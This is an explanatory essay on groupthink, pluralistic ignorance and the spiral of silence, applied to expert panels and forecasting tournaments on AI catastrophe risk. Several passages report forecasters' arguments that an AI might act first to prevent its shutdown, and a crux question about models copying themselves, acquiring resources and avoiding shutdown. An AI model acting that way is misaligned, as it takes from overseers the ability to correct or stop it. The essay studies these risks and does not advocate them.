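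Some of the confusion comes from measurement. Esser reports that when Richardson gave a commercial groupthink questionnaire to 284 people in 1994, the scales for individual symptoms had reliabilities between 0.02 and 0.46, where 1 is perfect. Members' own accounts are also unreliable, because members of a group that allows only minor objections may sincerely report that it welcomes dissent.

### A word with four meanings

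In a 2022 article, Aldag calls groupthink "a monument to truthiness", borrowing the comedian Stephen Colbert's word for what feels true regardless of evidence. He distinguishes four uses of the word, for too much agreement-seeking, for Janis's whole chain, for a set of faults caused by cohesion, and for whatever a group did before a bad outcome. The last is circular, since every group failure would then be groupthink. The evidence does not support the chain or the role of cohesion. Nobody disputes that people sometimes seek too much agreement, but psychologists knew this before Janis. Richard Schanck, for example, wrote about pluralistic ignorance in 1932.

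Aldag's comparison of the theory to the invented legend of suicidal lemmings goes too far, because Tetlock's team found support for several links and the findings on leaders are mostly consistent. Aldag's criticism that supporters have added and dropped parts of the theory to keep its name in use is more convincing.

The four meanings of groupthink matter because official inquiries have applied the term to expert bodies. In July 2004 the US Senate's intelligence committee blamed a "group think" dynamic for the judgment, made before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, that the country had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. It found that analysts had presumed the weapons existed, read ambiguous evidence as confirming this, and neglected their agencies' methods for challenging assumptions, such as devil's advocacy. The committee named Janis and listed what it had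 seen: few alternatives considered, selective gathering of information, pressure to conform or withhold criticism, and collective rationalization.

That covers about three of the eight symptoms and two of the defects, well short of Janis's own standard. The group was also a collection of large agencies, and the State Department's intelligence bureau had recorded its dissent on the nuclear question in the official estimate of October 2002. The committee made a good case that the analysts shared a mistaken presumption, but that does not show that a close-knit group suppressed its doubts.

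In 2011, the International Monetary Fund's evaluation office similarly attributed the Fund's failure to warn of the 2008 financial crisis partly to a "high degree of groupthink" among economists of similar training who thought a major crisis in a large rich country unlikely. The case for Janis's mechanism is stronger here because the evaluators also found self-censorship, with staff feeling they could not be too critical of the Fund's most powerful member countries. But these staff were deferring to powerful governments, which calls for different remedies than loyalty among colleagues does. The evaluators also blamed poor analytical methods and departments that did not work together.

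Dominic Cummings, former chief adviser to the British prime minister, used the word "groupthink" 15 times in his evidence to the House of Commons on the government's response to Covid-19. The social psychologists Stephen Reicher and John Drury replied that blaming groupthink hid the real reasons for the mistakes. In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded that groupthink had often undermined the advice ministers received on preparing for a pandemic. It found that the country had prepared for influenza, that ministers heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion, and that advisers lacked the freedom to dissent. These preparations took years of routine committee work, whereas Janis was writing about leaders under acute stress.

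All three inquiries began because something had gone wrong, so they share the flaw in Janis's choice of cases. None compared the failed body with a similar one that had judged correctly. They also leave open whether members had private doubts or shared the same training and sources, as Glaeser and Sunstein's credulous reasoners do. If members believed the consensus, asking for dissent would not have helped, because they had no doubts to report even in an anonymous questionnaire.

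### Janis's remedies

Janis recommended nine precautions, which Rose lists. Leaders should hold back their own preference at first and encourage criticism. Separate groups under different leaders should work on the same question, and each group should sometimes split into smaller groups. Members should discuss the group's ideas with trusted colleagues outside it, invite experts to challenge them, and appoint a devil's advocate. When facing a rival, they should spend time on its warning signals and possible intentions. They should also hold a "second-chance" meeting to reconsider before announcing a decision.

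The experiments on leaders support the advice that they hold back, at least as a way of getting more facts and options into the discussion. The Buenos Aires study indirectly supports splitting people up, since averaging the answers of four separate groups beat the average of a large crowd. Devil's advocates have done less well than real dissenters in hidden-profile tasks. Rose asked for more tests of the precautions, and Turner and colleagues warned that some could backfire. A group worried about its image may use a second-chance meeting to reassure itself, and may see a visiting critic as a further threat. Turner and colleagues tested only the excuse, so their warning is still a prediction.

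Making members accountable may also help prevent groupthink. In a 1991 experiment by Marceline Kroon and colleagues, groups whose members expected to answer for a decision found it harder to agree, shared influence more equally and made better decisions. A follow-up a year later found similar effects on the decision process in groups of men but not in groups of women. Accountability has not helped groups solve hidden profiles, so it may do more to discourage quick agreement than to get members to share facts.

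The right precaution for a panel of experts depends on McCauley's distinction. If members are complying with a leader or a majority they privately doubt, their doubts will show up in anonymous estimates, which are easy to collect. If they have come to believe the group's view, anonymous estimates will only repeat it, and the panel needs people who do not share its assumptions. Those people also need a chance to change the discussion. Fulbright, an outsider at the Bay of Pigs meeting, made his case, but the vote then went on around the table.

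## Surveys of what experts believe and what they think colleagues believe

An anonymous estimate can show that a panellist privately disagrees with the group, but not why the panellist kept quiet. A common explanation combines two separate claims. The first is that people misjudge what their colleagues think (pluralistic ignorance), and the second is that people who believe they are outnumbered say nothing (the spiral of silence).

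Misjudging what colleagues believe and staying silent can each happen without the other. A researcher may wrongly think that nobody shares her worry about a new AI system and still raise it at every meeting, while another may say nothing because he knows that most of his colleagues disagree with him.

### Student drinking and a train journey

In 1931 the psychologists Daniel Katz and Floyd Allport described students who would personally have admitted members of minorities to their fraternities but thought the other members would object. In 1993 Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller asked students at Princeton how comfortable they were with drinking on campus, and how comfortable the average student was. On average, the students rated themselves less comfortable than the average student, which can't be true of a whole student body. Over a semester, the women's attitudes did not move towards the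 norm they had wrongly imagined, but the men's did, so a mistaken belief about a group can become partly true.

The gap could also arise if students understated their comfort to look responsible. One way to check is to correct the mistaken belief and see whether behaviour changes. In *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students*, Schroeder and Prentice (1998) had new students join a discussion of either pluralistic ignorance or how individuals make decisions when drinking. Four to six months later, those who had discussed pluralistic ignorance reported drinking less. This suggests that the mistaken belief had affected their drinking, although students who learn that their classmates dislike heavy drinking may also be more likely to under-report it.

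The German pollster Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann published her theory of the spiral of silence in 1974. According to Nekmat's (2019) summary of the theory, fear of ostracism keeps people quiet. In her surveys, people imagined a long train journey with a stranger who brought up a disputed topic, and said whether they would want to join the conversation.

To show that members of a group both misjudge their colleagues' beliefs and withhold their own, researchers need to ask the same population what each person privately believes, how many of the others they think agree, and whether they would state that belief in front of the others. Researchers need the private beliefs to tell whether the people who stay quiet are really outnumbered, and the answers about speaking to tell whether the misjudgement affects what anyone says.

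### How large the effects are

Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, pooled 79 papers containing 434 measured perceptions and more than a million observations. They found that misperceptions were widespread and that errors on a given question usually fell on the same side of the truth. People made much larger errors about members of other groups than about members of their own. Members of an expert panel might therefore judge one another's views fairly well, unless they come from rival camps.

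People's guesses about others' views also tended to follow their own. Worried experts usually give a higher estimate of how many colleagues are worried than unworried experts do, even if both estimates are too low.

Correcting such errors can change what people do. Bursztyn and two colleagues found that most young married men in Saudi Arabia privately supported women working outside the home but underestimated how many other men did. When the researchers told a randomly chosen group of them the true figure, those men became more likely to sign their wives up for a job-matching service.

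The evidence on silence is weaker. *The “Spiral of Silence” Revisited* (2018), a meta-analysis by Jörg Matthes and colleagues, combined 66 studies of whether people are more willing to express a political opinion when they think others share it. They were, but the correlation was only about 0.10. If half of all people speak up and half feel supported, that correlation means 55% of those who feel supported speak up, compared with 45% of the rest. The link was stronger when people talked with family, friends or neighbours about issues that touched their own lives, which may be closer to how colleagues talk.

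The spiral of silence is a theory about a process, so a weak link between perceived opinion and willingness to speak at one moment could still build up over time. In 2012 Tamás Bodor reviewed 32 studies that had each measured people at a single point in time and found that 28 had paid no attention to timing. In *Observing the “spiral” in the spiral of silence*, Matthes analysed a survey that had questioned the same people about unemployment in three waves. Changes in how they saw the climate of opinion went with changes in their willingness to speak, as Noelle-Neumann had predicted. Following people over time is the right way to test the theory, but one issue in one panel is thin support for a general claim.

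### What language researchers thought in 2022

Few of these studies concern experts judging their own field. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the field that language models come from. They ran the survey in May and June, several months before ChatGPT came out, so the results can show how well researchers knew their colleagues' views at the time, but not what they think today.

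The researchers targeted people who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years. About 6,300 people qualified, and 327 (roughly 5%) answered. For each of 32 statements, respondents chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree", or said they couldn't judge. They then predicted what share of the target group would agree, choosing one of five ranges from 0–20% to 80–100%. The table shows eight of the statements, with the average prediction calculated from the midpoint of each range.

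| Statement | Predicted agreement | Actual agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing methods will solve practically any important problem in NLP | 47% | 17% |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | 53% | 82% |
| The field focuses too much on benchmarks (standard tests) | 65% | 88% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 48% | 67% |
| One of the five most-cited systems of 2030 will probably draw on linguistics or cognitive science | 42% | 61% |
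| AI could plausibly bring change on the scale of the Industrial Revolution this century | 57% | 73% |
| Artificial general intelligence should be a significant priority for NLP researchers | 56% | 58% |
| AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe as bad as all-out nuclear war this century | 37% | 36% |

Some of the gaps may come from the way people guess, as Michael and colleagues note. Someone who has no idea what colleagues think will guess near 50%, so averaging such guesses makes any lopsided opinion look more disputed than it is. This could explain much of the error about benchmarks, where respondents knew which side had the majority but not how large it was.

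This kind of caution can't move an average guess past 50%, however. On the usefulness of linguistics and cognitive science, 61% agreed but the average guess was 42%, so respondents mistook a majority view for a minority one. That fits the definition of pluralistic ignorance, and the result on dubious research barely fits it. The error about scaling is the largest in the survey, but respondents still guessed that a slim majority of their colleagues rejected the idea.

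The average guess about catastrophe was almost exactly right, but an accurate average can come from inaccurate individual guesses. If half of the researchers had chosen 0–20% and the other half 60–80%, the average would have been 40%, although everybody would have been wrong by at least 26 points. Across all the questions, the typical guess was off by about 20 points, partly because the ranges were wide. Respondents who called themselves completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, at 20.9 points.

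The question was also loosely worded. It asked whether a catastrophe was "plausible", which could mean a probability of 1% or 30%. Members of a community could agree on whether it was plausible and still be badly mistaken about the probabilities their colleagues assign to it. Some respondents said they would have agreed with a milder comparison than nuclear war, and others objected to the idea that AI makes decisions.

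Michael and colleagues asked researchers what they believed and what they thought colleagues believed, but not whether they would express their opinions in public. They suggest that researchers who doubt the field's scientific standards may be less likely to say so publicly, or that colleagues see the vocal critics as less representative than they are. One of their background questions gives some indirect support. Eighteen per cent of respondents regularly posted about NLP on Twitter and 58% followed it without posting much, so about three in four of those who used it were mostly an audience and took their impression of the field partly from the other quarter.

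A survey can also find a misperception that doesn't exist if its respondents differ from the people whose views they predict. Americans made up 58% of the respondents but 35% of the members of the field's main association, and 73% of respondents worked in academia. Respondents from industry agreed less often that NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences, but 68% of them still agreed, well above the predicted 53%, so an excess of academics can't explain that gap. Where the prediction missed by only a few points, a different sample could have reversed the result.

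### Philosophers, climate scientists and alignment researchers

The NLP survey was modeled on a 2009 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, who also asked philosophers to predict the results. The predictions were quite inaccurate. Bourget and Chalmers suspected that the received wisdom in a field often reflects "what most people think most people think".

Matto Mildenberger and Dustin Tingley surveyed members of the public, political elites and intellectual elites in the United States and China, and found that all of these groups underestimated how many others held pro-climate views. In a survey published in 2024, Seth Wynes and colleagues asked 211 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change authors how much future warming they expected and how much they thought their peers expected. The two answers were closely related, which suggests that even specialists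 who write consensus reports together tend to assume that others think as they do.

Surveys closer to AI risk have mostly covered narrower questions. In 2024, the software company AE Studio surveyed about 375 people for *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*. Some were alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, and others belonged to effective altruism (EA), a movement concerned with doing the most good. The alignment researchers mostly thought that work on AI capabilities was compatible with work on alignment, but predicted that their community would disagree. Both groups overestimated how much their communities valued intelligence compared with qualities such as the ability to collaborate.

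A comment on the AE Studio post reports that much larger samples of effective altruists give different figures for which causes they favour, and that highly engaged members differ from the rest. This problem could affect any such survey, because if a survey mismeasures actual opinion, it also mismeasures the error in people's guesses about it. CaML's more recent *Community polls on alignment controversies II* started from the organisers' impression that people disagree widely about where alignment researchers stand. It began with a panel of 15 alignment researchers.

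A researcher could ask the staff of one AI company three questions: what chance they give to an AI catastrophe in the next ten years, what they think the company's median answer will be, and whether they would state their own number at an all-staff meeting. Some forecasting panels already ask members to predict one another's answers, but the third question is needed to test whether people who misjudge their colleagues' views also keep quiet about their own.

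### Ten panellists, two of them silent

Suppose a panel of ten is asked for the chance of an AI catastrophe. Four members privately think it is 20% and six think it is 2%. Two of the four say nothing in the meeting because each assumes no one else shares their estimate.

| | Members heard at 20% | Members heard at 2% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret ballot | 4 | 6 | 9.2% |
| Discussion, counting those who speak | 2 | 6 | 6.5% |
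| Discussion, taking silence as agreement with the majority | 2 | 8 | 5.6% |

The discussion has lowered the estimate by about a third although nobody changed their mind. It has also made a minority of 40% look like one of 25%, or 20% if the chair takes silence for agreement. If one of the two remaining dissenters also goes silent, the average of those still speaking falls to 4.6%, and if both do, it falls to 2%. The median of the ballot is also 2%, so an organiser who used it would have to look at the individual answers to see that four people disagreed.

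The silent members of this panel really are in the minority, so this is not yet pluralistic ignorance. It would be if six members estimated 20% and four of them kept quiet. The panel would then hear two estimates of 20% and four of 2%, and most members would wrongly conclude that theirs was the minority view.

Silence can also push the estimate up. In a group where concern about AI is the respectable opinion, two of the six at 2% might say nothing, and the average of those who speak would then be 11%.

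In the example, the minority is much more likely to stay silent than the surveys suggest. Half of the minority and none of the majority keep quiet, which amounts to a correlation of about 0.6 between feeling supported and speaking. If 55% of the majority and 45% of the minority spoke, which corresponds to the pooled correlation of 0.10, the average among those who spoke would be about 8.4%, less than a percentage point below the ballot average. A panel would need unusual pressure, or several rounds of a spiral of silence, to reach the figures in the table. But a ballot takes almost no effort, so an organiser can justify holding one without being sure that the problem is large.

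### What AI company staff have said in public

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced that he was leaving the industry. TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026) reports his claim that AI developers sincerely think the technology might wipe out humanity before 2030. In his account, many people at OpenAI had not grasped the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them but felt locked in a race. He said senior employees were more worried than others.

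These are claims about what colleagues believe, which the NLP researchers typically misjudged by about 20 points. Coxon had worked at both companies, so he should be a better judge than an outsider, but people's guesses about others tend to follow their own views, and his probably did too.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger personally put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%, and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He considered the risk from current models low. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, calls this statement unprompted, although Hubinger was answering Coxon.

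Hubinger's reply confirms that at least one senior person holds such a view and felt able to publish it while still employed, but it doesn't show how common the view is. He wrote that "we" believe AI could kill everyone, but the number he gave was only his own.

It also counts somewhat against the idea that worried staff at Anthropic have to hide their worry. The company itself had warned in June about AI systems that improve themselves. If Coxon is right that senior people there are the most worried, an employee who privately puts the risk at 0.1% may have more reason to keep quiet than one who puts it at 20%. Resignation letters would not reveal that silence, because people who think the risk is small have no reason to resign over it.

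Stanciuc instead reads the exchange as a trap in which everyone thinks the risk is real but nobody believes they can stop it alone, because a less careful competitor would take the lead. If that is correct, the staff already know what their colleagues think, so pluralistic ignorance is not the obstacle and a survey of their views would change little.

David Robinson's resignation from OpenAI became public a few weeks later. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he wrote in *The Atlantic* that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and that rushing from launch to launch left OpenAI too little room for care. OpenAI answered that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. Robinson worked there for three and a half years, so his account of the company's habits deserves weight. But his criticism of its culture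 tells us little about how many of his former colleagues privately agree with him or what odds of catastrophe they would give.

The number of public critics depends on how many people hold a view and how likely each is to say so. Five critics could come from ten worried employees who each had an even chance of speaking, or from 500 who each had a 1% chance. Coxon and Robinson both made their criticisms when they left. Perhaps they could not have made them earlier, or perhaps the most worried people are the ones who leave, or perhaps journalists pay more attention to a resignation than to a memo. Only an anonymous survey of the staff who stayed could distinguish between these explanations.

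### Uncertainty and secrecy as reasons for silence

Panellists may stay silent because they are unsure rather than afraid. The two silent members in the example might have written 20% without being able to defend it, and accepted any number from 1% to 30%. Silence would then be reasonable, and a secret ballot that counted their 20% in full would overstate what they know. Giving those two half weight makes the average 8.0%, which lies between the results of the ballot and the discussion.

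The NLP survey offers a little evidence on how common this is. Respondents could say that they knew too little to judge, and this was the most frequent reason for not taking a side. On every statement, fewer than one in five people avoided taking a side, and on most statements fewer than one in ten did. Few people therefore admitted ignorance, but Michael and colleagues had told respondents to choose a side even if they had only a slight preference, so some who answered "weakly agree" might well have stayed out of a discussion.

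Confidentiality is a stronger rival explanation inside companies. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers over the alleged mishandling of sensitive information, with no reported link to Robinson's departure. Staff who read such news may avoid discussing risk with outsiders even if all their colleagues share their view. But a duty of secrecy covers facts more clearly than opinions. Hubinger, for example, published a probability without revealing any internal evidence. An expert bound by secrecy could give a panel a number but not the reasons for it, and the other members could reasonably question how much weight to give it.

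These explanations lead to different behaviour, so an organiser can test them. Suppose the organiser shows the panel its anonymous estimates after the discussion, and the two silent members learn that four people estimated 20%. If they kept quiet because they thought they were alone, they should now be more willing to argue their case. If they were unsure, they will still have little to say, and their written estimates should have wide ranges. If they are protecting a secret, they may repeat the number and decline to explain it, even in an anonymous chat.

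## Forecasting panels on AI catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and use predictions, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The institute recruited 169 people to estimate the chances of human extinction and other global disasters, and gave them four months to persuade one another. It collected private estimates before anyone talked, put people with opposing views on the same teams and paid for good arguments. The tournament had many of the features that the experiments suggest improve discussion.

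### Four months of argument

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists. Of the specialists, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear risks, 9 on climate and 15 on threats to humanity in general. Ezra Karger, an economist who ran the tournament with Philip Tetlock and others, describes the design in Rodriguez and Harris's (2024) interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

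In the first stage, each person made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. In the second, superforecasters and specialists worked in separate teams, with the specialist teams mixing all the fields, and everyone could revise. In the third, the organisers merged the teams so that superforecasters and specialists had to deal with each other. In the last stage, each team read the other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants explained their forecasts in writing throughout, and Karger thinks they produced more than five million words.

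All participants estimated the risks from AI, nuclear war and other sources by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and counted any fall in the population to below 5,000 as extinction. They spent about six months on such definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction. Participants also answered a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions.

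Accuracy is hard to reward when a question won't resolve until 2100. Rose Hadshar's account of the AI results, written with the institute, explains that the tournament therefore used reciprocal scoring for questions that resolve after 2030. Each person gave their own forecast and also predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. They scored higher the closer those predictions were to the groups' actual forecasts. Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the organisers paid the winners cash prizes.

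Reciprocal scoring measures how well people predict others' opinions, in the hope that those who do this well also know more about the future. Some evidence supports this for short-run questions, but nobody knows whether it holds for long-run ones. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all the AI experts. Superforecasters scored better than experts mainly because they were better at predicting one another. Hadshar suggests that this may reflect a small social circle whose members had often discussed forecasts.

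### How far the numbers moved

The table gives the median forecasts that Karger and Hadshar report.

| Median forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2100, before discussion | 0.5% | 6% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100, after discussion | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2100, after discussion | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes a catastrophe by 2050, after discussion | 0.73% | 5% |
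| AI causes a catastrophe by 2030, after discussion | 0.01% | 0.35% |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' extinction forecasts fell from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, while the ratio between them fell proportionally less, from 12 to about 8. On a ratio scale, the experts moved a little over a quarter of the way toward the superforecasters, who moved slightly further away. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially moved the other.

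Karger doubts that persuasion caused even the experts' shift. Public attention to AI safety was growing at the time, which could have reassured them. The change is statistically significant by the usual test only if the forecasts are treated as independent, and they were not, because the forecasters had spent months on the same teams.

Only 111 people, 72 superforecasters and 39 specialists, completed all four stages. About half of the specialists dropped out. If the AI experts dropped out at the same rate as the other specialists, about 16 of them finished, yet the final median extinction forecast is based on 29. That median probably includes forecasts from people who had stopped taking part and so could not revise them in response to later arguments.

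These medians are sensitive to which forecasters are included. The median tournament forecast of AI extinction was 0.38% among all 88 superforecasters who gave one, but 0.225% among the 78 who also answered a survey after the tournament. That difference is larger than the change in the superforecasters' median over four months of discussion.

### Where the two groups agreed

The two groups agreed on the chance of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, which both put at about 0.004% by 2100. Karger takes this as evidence that the experts were not simply more pessimistic about everything. Asteroid impacts also leave a record that forecasters can use to estimate how often they happen and to correct implausible estimates.

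Even on AI, the groups were closer on how likely a catastrophe was to end in extinction. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives about 18% for superforecasters and about 25% for experts. This calculation is rough, since a ratio of medians need not match what any individual believed, but it suggests that the groups mostly disagreed about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

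The superforecasters and the experts also expected similar progress in AI. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. But the experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

In the follow-up survey, respondents estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 on the assumption that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world to a similar degree, would exist by 2070. Superforecasters put it at 1% and AI experts at 6%. Without that assumption, the same respondents had given 0.225% and 2%. The assumption therefore reduces the ratio between the two groups' estimates only from about nine to six, and most of the disagreement that remains is about what powerful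 AI would do and whether people could control it.

The arguments Hadshar collected from the teams fit this. Sceptics said it would be extremely difficult to kill millions of people in remote places, that an AI would have little reason to bother, and that humans would defend themselves and keep AI away from critical systems. Worried participants answered that people would hand over control because doing so would be much more efficient, that an AI might act first to prevent its shutdown, and that it might need to succeed only once. These claims are all harder to check than the frequency of asteroids.

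### What the theories of discussion predicted

The second stage resembles a polarization experiment, since like-minded people talked among themselves. Group polarization would have pushed the superforecasters' low estimates lower and the AI experts' high ones higher. The superforecasters' median did fall, but the experts' fell too. However, these figures come from the beginning and the end, so they would not show whether the experts' median rose in the second stage and then fell after they met the superforecasters. The experts' teams also mixed people from several fields, so they may not have been very like-minded about AI.

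Groupthink is a theory about groups that agree too easily, so it does not fit a gap that persisted, though it could still have operated inside each camp. One participant wondered afterwards whether strong team identities had made people stubborn, which is closer to the rivalry that Sunstein thought would strengthen polarization.

The hidden-profile experiments suggest that each side may have discounted what only the other side knew. AI experts had technical knowledge that many superforecasters lacked, and superforecasters had experience of how often dramatic predictions fail. Karger recalls exchanges in which an expert cited the estimates in *The Precipice*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, and a superforecaster replied that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. That reply was reasonable, because an estimate given without reasons is hard to evaluate. In other exchanges, someone pointed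 out a fact that a teammate had overlooked, and the teammate revised their forecast.

Karger and colleagues offer a different explanation. They found that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were. They think this looks more like seeking confirmation than weighing evidence carefully, and that people can seek confirmation more freely when nobody will soon prove them wrong.

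The overestimate is the reverse of pluralistic ignorance, and it fits survey findings that people tend to assume others share their views.

The other half of the argument is weaker, because honest forecasters can also agree about the near future and disagree about the distant one. If one expects something to grow by 3% a year and another expects 7%, their forecasts differ by about 8% after two years, but by a factor of nearly 20 after 78 years, in 2100. Karger similarly says in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris that the start of an exponential curve is hard to tell from a flat line.

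### Did people within the groups move closer together?

A group's median can stay the same while its members converge, so the medians in the table cannot show whether the spread of opinion within teams shrank. The standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, works badly here because one extreme answer can dominate it. In a discussion of the institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the researcher Molly Hickman noted that the highest first-stage superforecaster estimate of AI extinction by 2030 was 21.9%. The final median was one in a million. Among 88 forecasters, a single answer of 21.9% would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. If that one person came down to 1%, the standard deviation would fall sharply even if the other 87 had not moved.

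At the other end, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, between five and eight superforecasters answered zero on each of four questions about extinction. Some were probably rounding a tiny number, but no argument could have changed the forecast of anyone who meant exactly zero, because starting odds of zero stay at zero whatever likelihood ratio multiplies them.

A better test would compare each person's first and last forecasts as ratios to determine whether members of the same team had moved closer to one another than to members of other teams. It would also need to leave out people who had stopped updating.

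### Complaints from the participants

Several participants later described the discussions as thin. One said that only about a third of his team took part and that the quality was little better than ordinary internet argument. Another remembered people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is logically inconsistent. A third participant thought the best discussions came in the later stages, so experiences varied between teams.

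The format probably contributed. Participants wrote comments on an online platform instead of talking, and some said afterwards that they had wanted calls to work out why they disagreed. They had already been taking part for months by the time the superforecasters met the specialists, and the organisers did not require anyone to post. One superforecaster said that discussion had become much less useful after a couple of weeks, and that the organisers had spread everyone's effort over 59 questions when most of it should have gone to a few central disagreements.

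The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research papers, released two evaluations of the tournament's report in the summer of 2024. *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of those evaluations with the 2025 paper, lists the evaluators' main concerns but is labelled as unverified. The evaluators questioned the choice of experts, the lack of training, the loss of participants and the statistical treatment of people who had influenced one another. They also asked whether the organisers had anchored participants by showing them earlier forecasts. A reader of the tournament's report counted seven such forecasts in the material on AI risk, four of them exactly 5%, close to the experts' initial median of 6%.

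According to the same comparison, the 2025 paper acknowledges that people may find it easier to change their minds in private, and suggests keeping forecasts anonymous in all four stages next time. In the tournament, forecasters were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage. This suggestion is consistent with the experiments in which revising privately worked better than trying to reach agreement, but anonymity alone would not have made silent team members contribute.

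### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried people

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023 with a much smaller group and more intensive discussion. It ran an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It recruited 11 people who were sceptical of AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 who were concerned about it. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the participants as generalist forecasters and experts who disagreed about the risk to humanity over the next century.

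The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at about 25%, and the sceptics put it at about 0.1%. Participants spent roughly 50 to 100 hours on the problem, and Karger says that by the end they largely understood one another's arguments. Their estimates still hardly converged. This is evidence against too little engagement being the main reason for the tournament's result, although the organisers had chosen participants for their opposing views, and such people are the least likely to change their minds.

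The researchers considered four explanations for the disagreement. Participants might not have engaged properly, or they might have had different expectations for the next few years, different expectations for the long run, or different views of the world that went well beyond AI. Karger thinks the evidence favours the last two.

To test the second explanation, participants looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change somebody's mind. They forecast whether certain events would happen by 2030, and said what they would believe about the risk by 2100 in each case. One question was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models, or a similar independent body would conclude that the best models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Another was whether major powers would fight a declared war lasting at least a year. Such a war would have changed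 the concerned group's estimate a lot, perhaps because they expected governments at war to spend heavily on AI.

The first of these questions shows why a crux can fail to settle anything. The sceptics gave about a 1% chance that an independent body would reach this conclusion, and said that if it did, their estimate of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%. Someone whose beliefs are consistent can't expect to move in a particular direction on average, so the 0.1% has to be a weighted average of the estimates they would hold in each case:

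*0.1% = 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × x*

Solving for *x* gives 0.09%, so the sceptics would expect their estimate to stay almost the same. If the conclusion did come, their estimate would rise tenfold to 1%, still far below the 25% the concerned group started with.

A useful crux is an event that both sides think might happen and that would greatly change at least one side's forecast. The best question the participants found would be expected to close about one percentage point of the 25-point gap. To find better questions for *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters, which produced 75 questions.

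Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. "Very bad" was broader than extinction, and included AI causing the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing. The groups therefore disagreed partly about how soon AI would become dangerous. Someone who expects the danger in 2300 has reason to give a very low probability of catastrophe by 2100 and still take the risk seriously.

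Disagreement may also come from unfamiliarity with AI safety. The survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts knew little about the field's central ideas, and that those who knew least were also the least worried. If ignorance explained the disagreement, explaining the ideas should resolve it, but the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration stayed sceptical after dozens of hours. People who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its dangers, so worry may lead to knowledge rather than the reverse.

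### Thirty-eight questions with answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-run questions had been resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall. This result gives no reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction risk.

Both groups had underestimated some of the progress in AI. The superforecasters predicted that the largest AI training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, and the experts predicted $65 million. Karger said in 2024 that he expected both figures to be too low. This also casts doubt on the tournament's dates for advanced AI, because people who expected less spending would also have expected slower progress. All these forecasts were made by October 2022, just before ChatGPT came out.

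The similar accuracy of the forecasters most and least worried about AI on 38 questions is weak evidence about which group is right about the long run. Karger had predicted that the results would be muddled, because the most worried third of participants and the least worried third gave similar short-run forecasts. Suppose the worried group gave a 60% probability on each of 38 unrelated questions, the unworried group gave 55%, and the true probability was 60% each time. On average, the outcomes would favour the worried group by odds of only about 1.2 to 1. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk tournament* reports that short-run accuracy had no correlation with beliefs about existential risk.

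The same analysis found that the median forecast was better than the typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that it also beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat a forecast that extended existing trends. These simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen.

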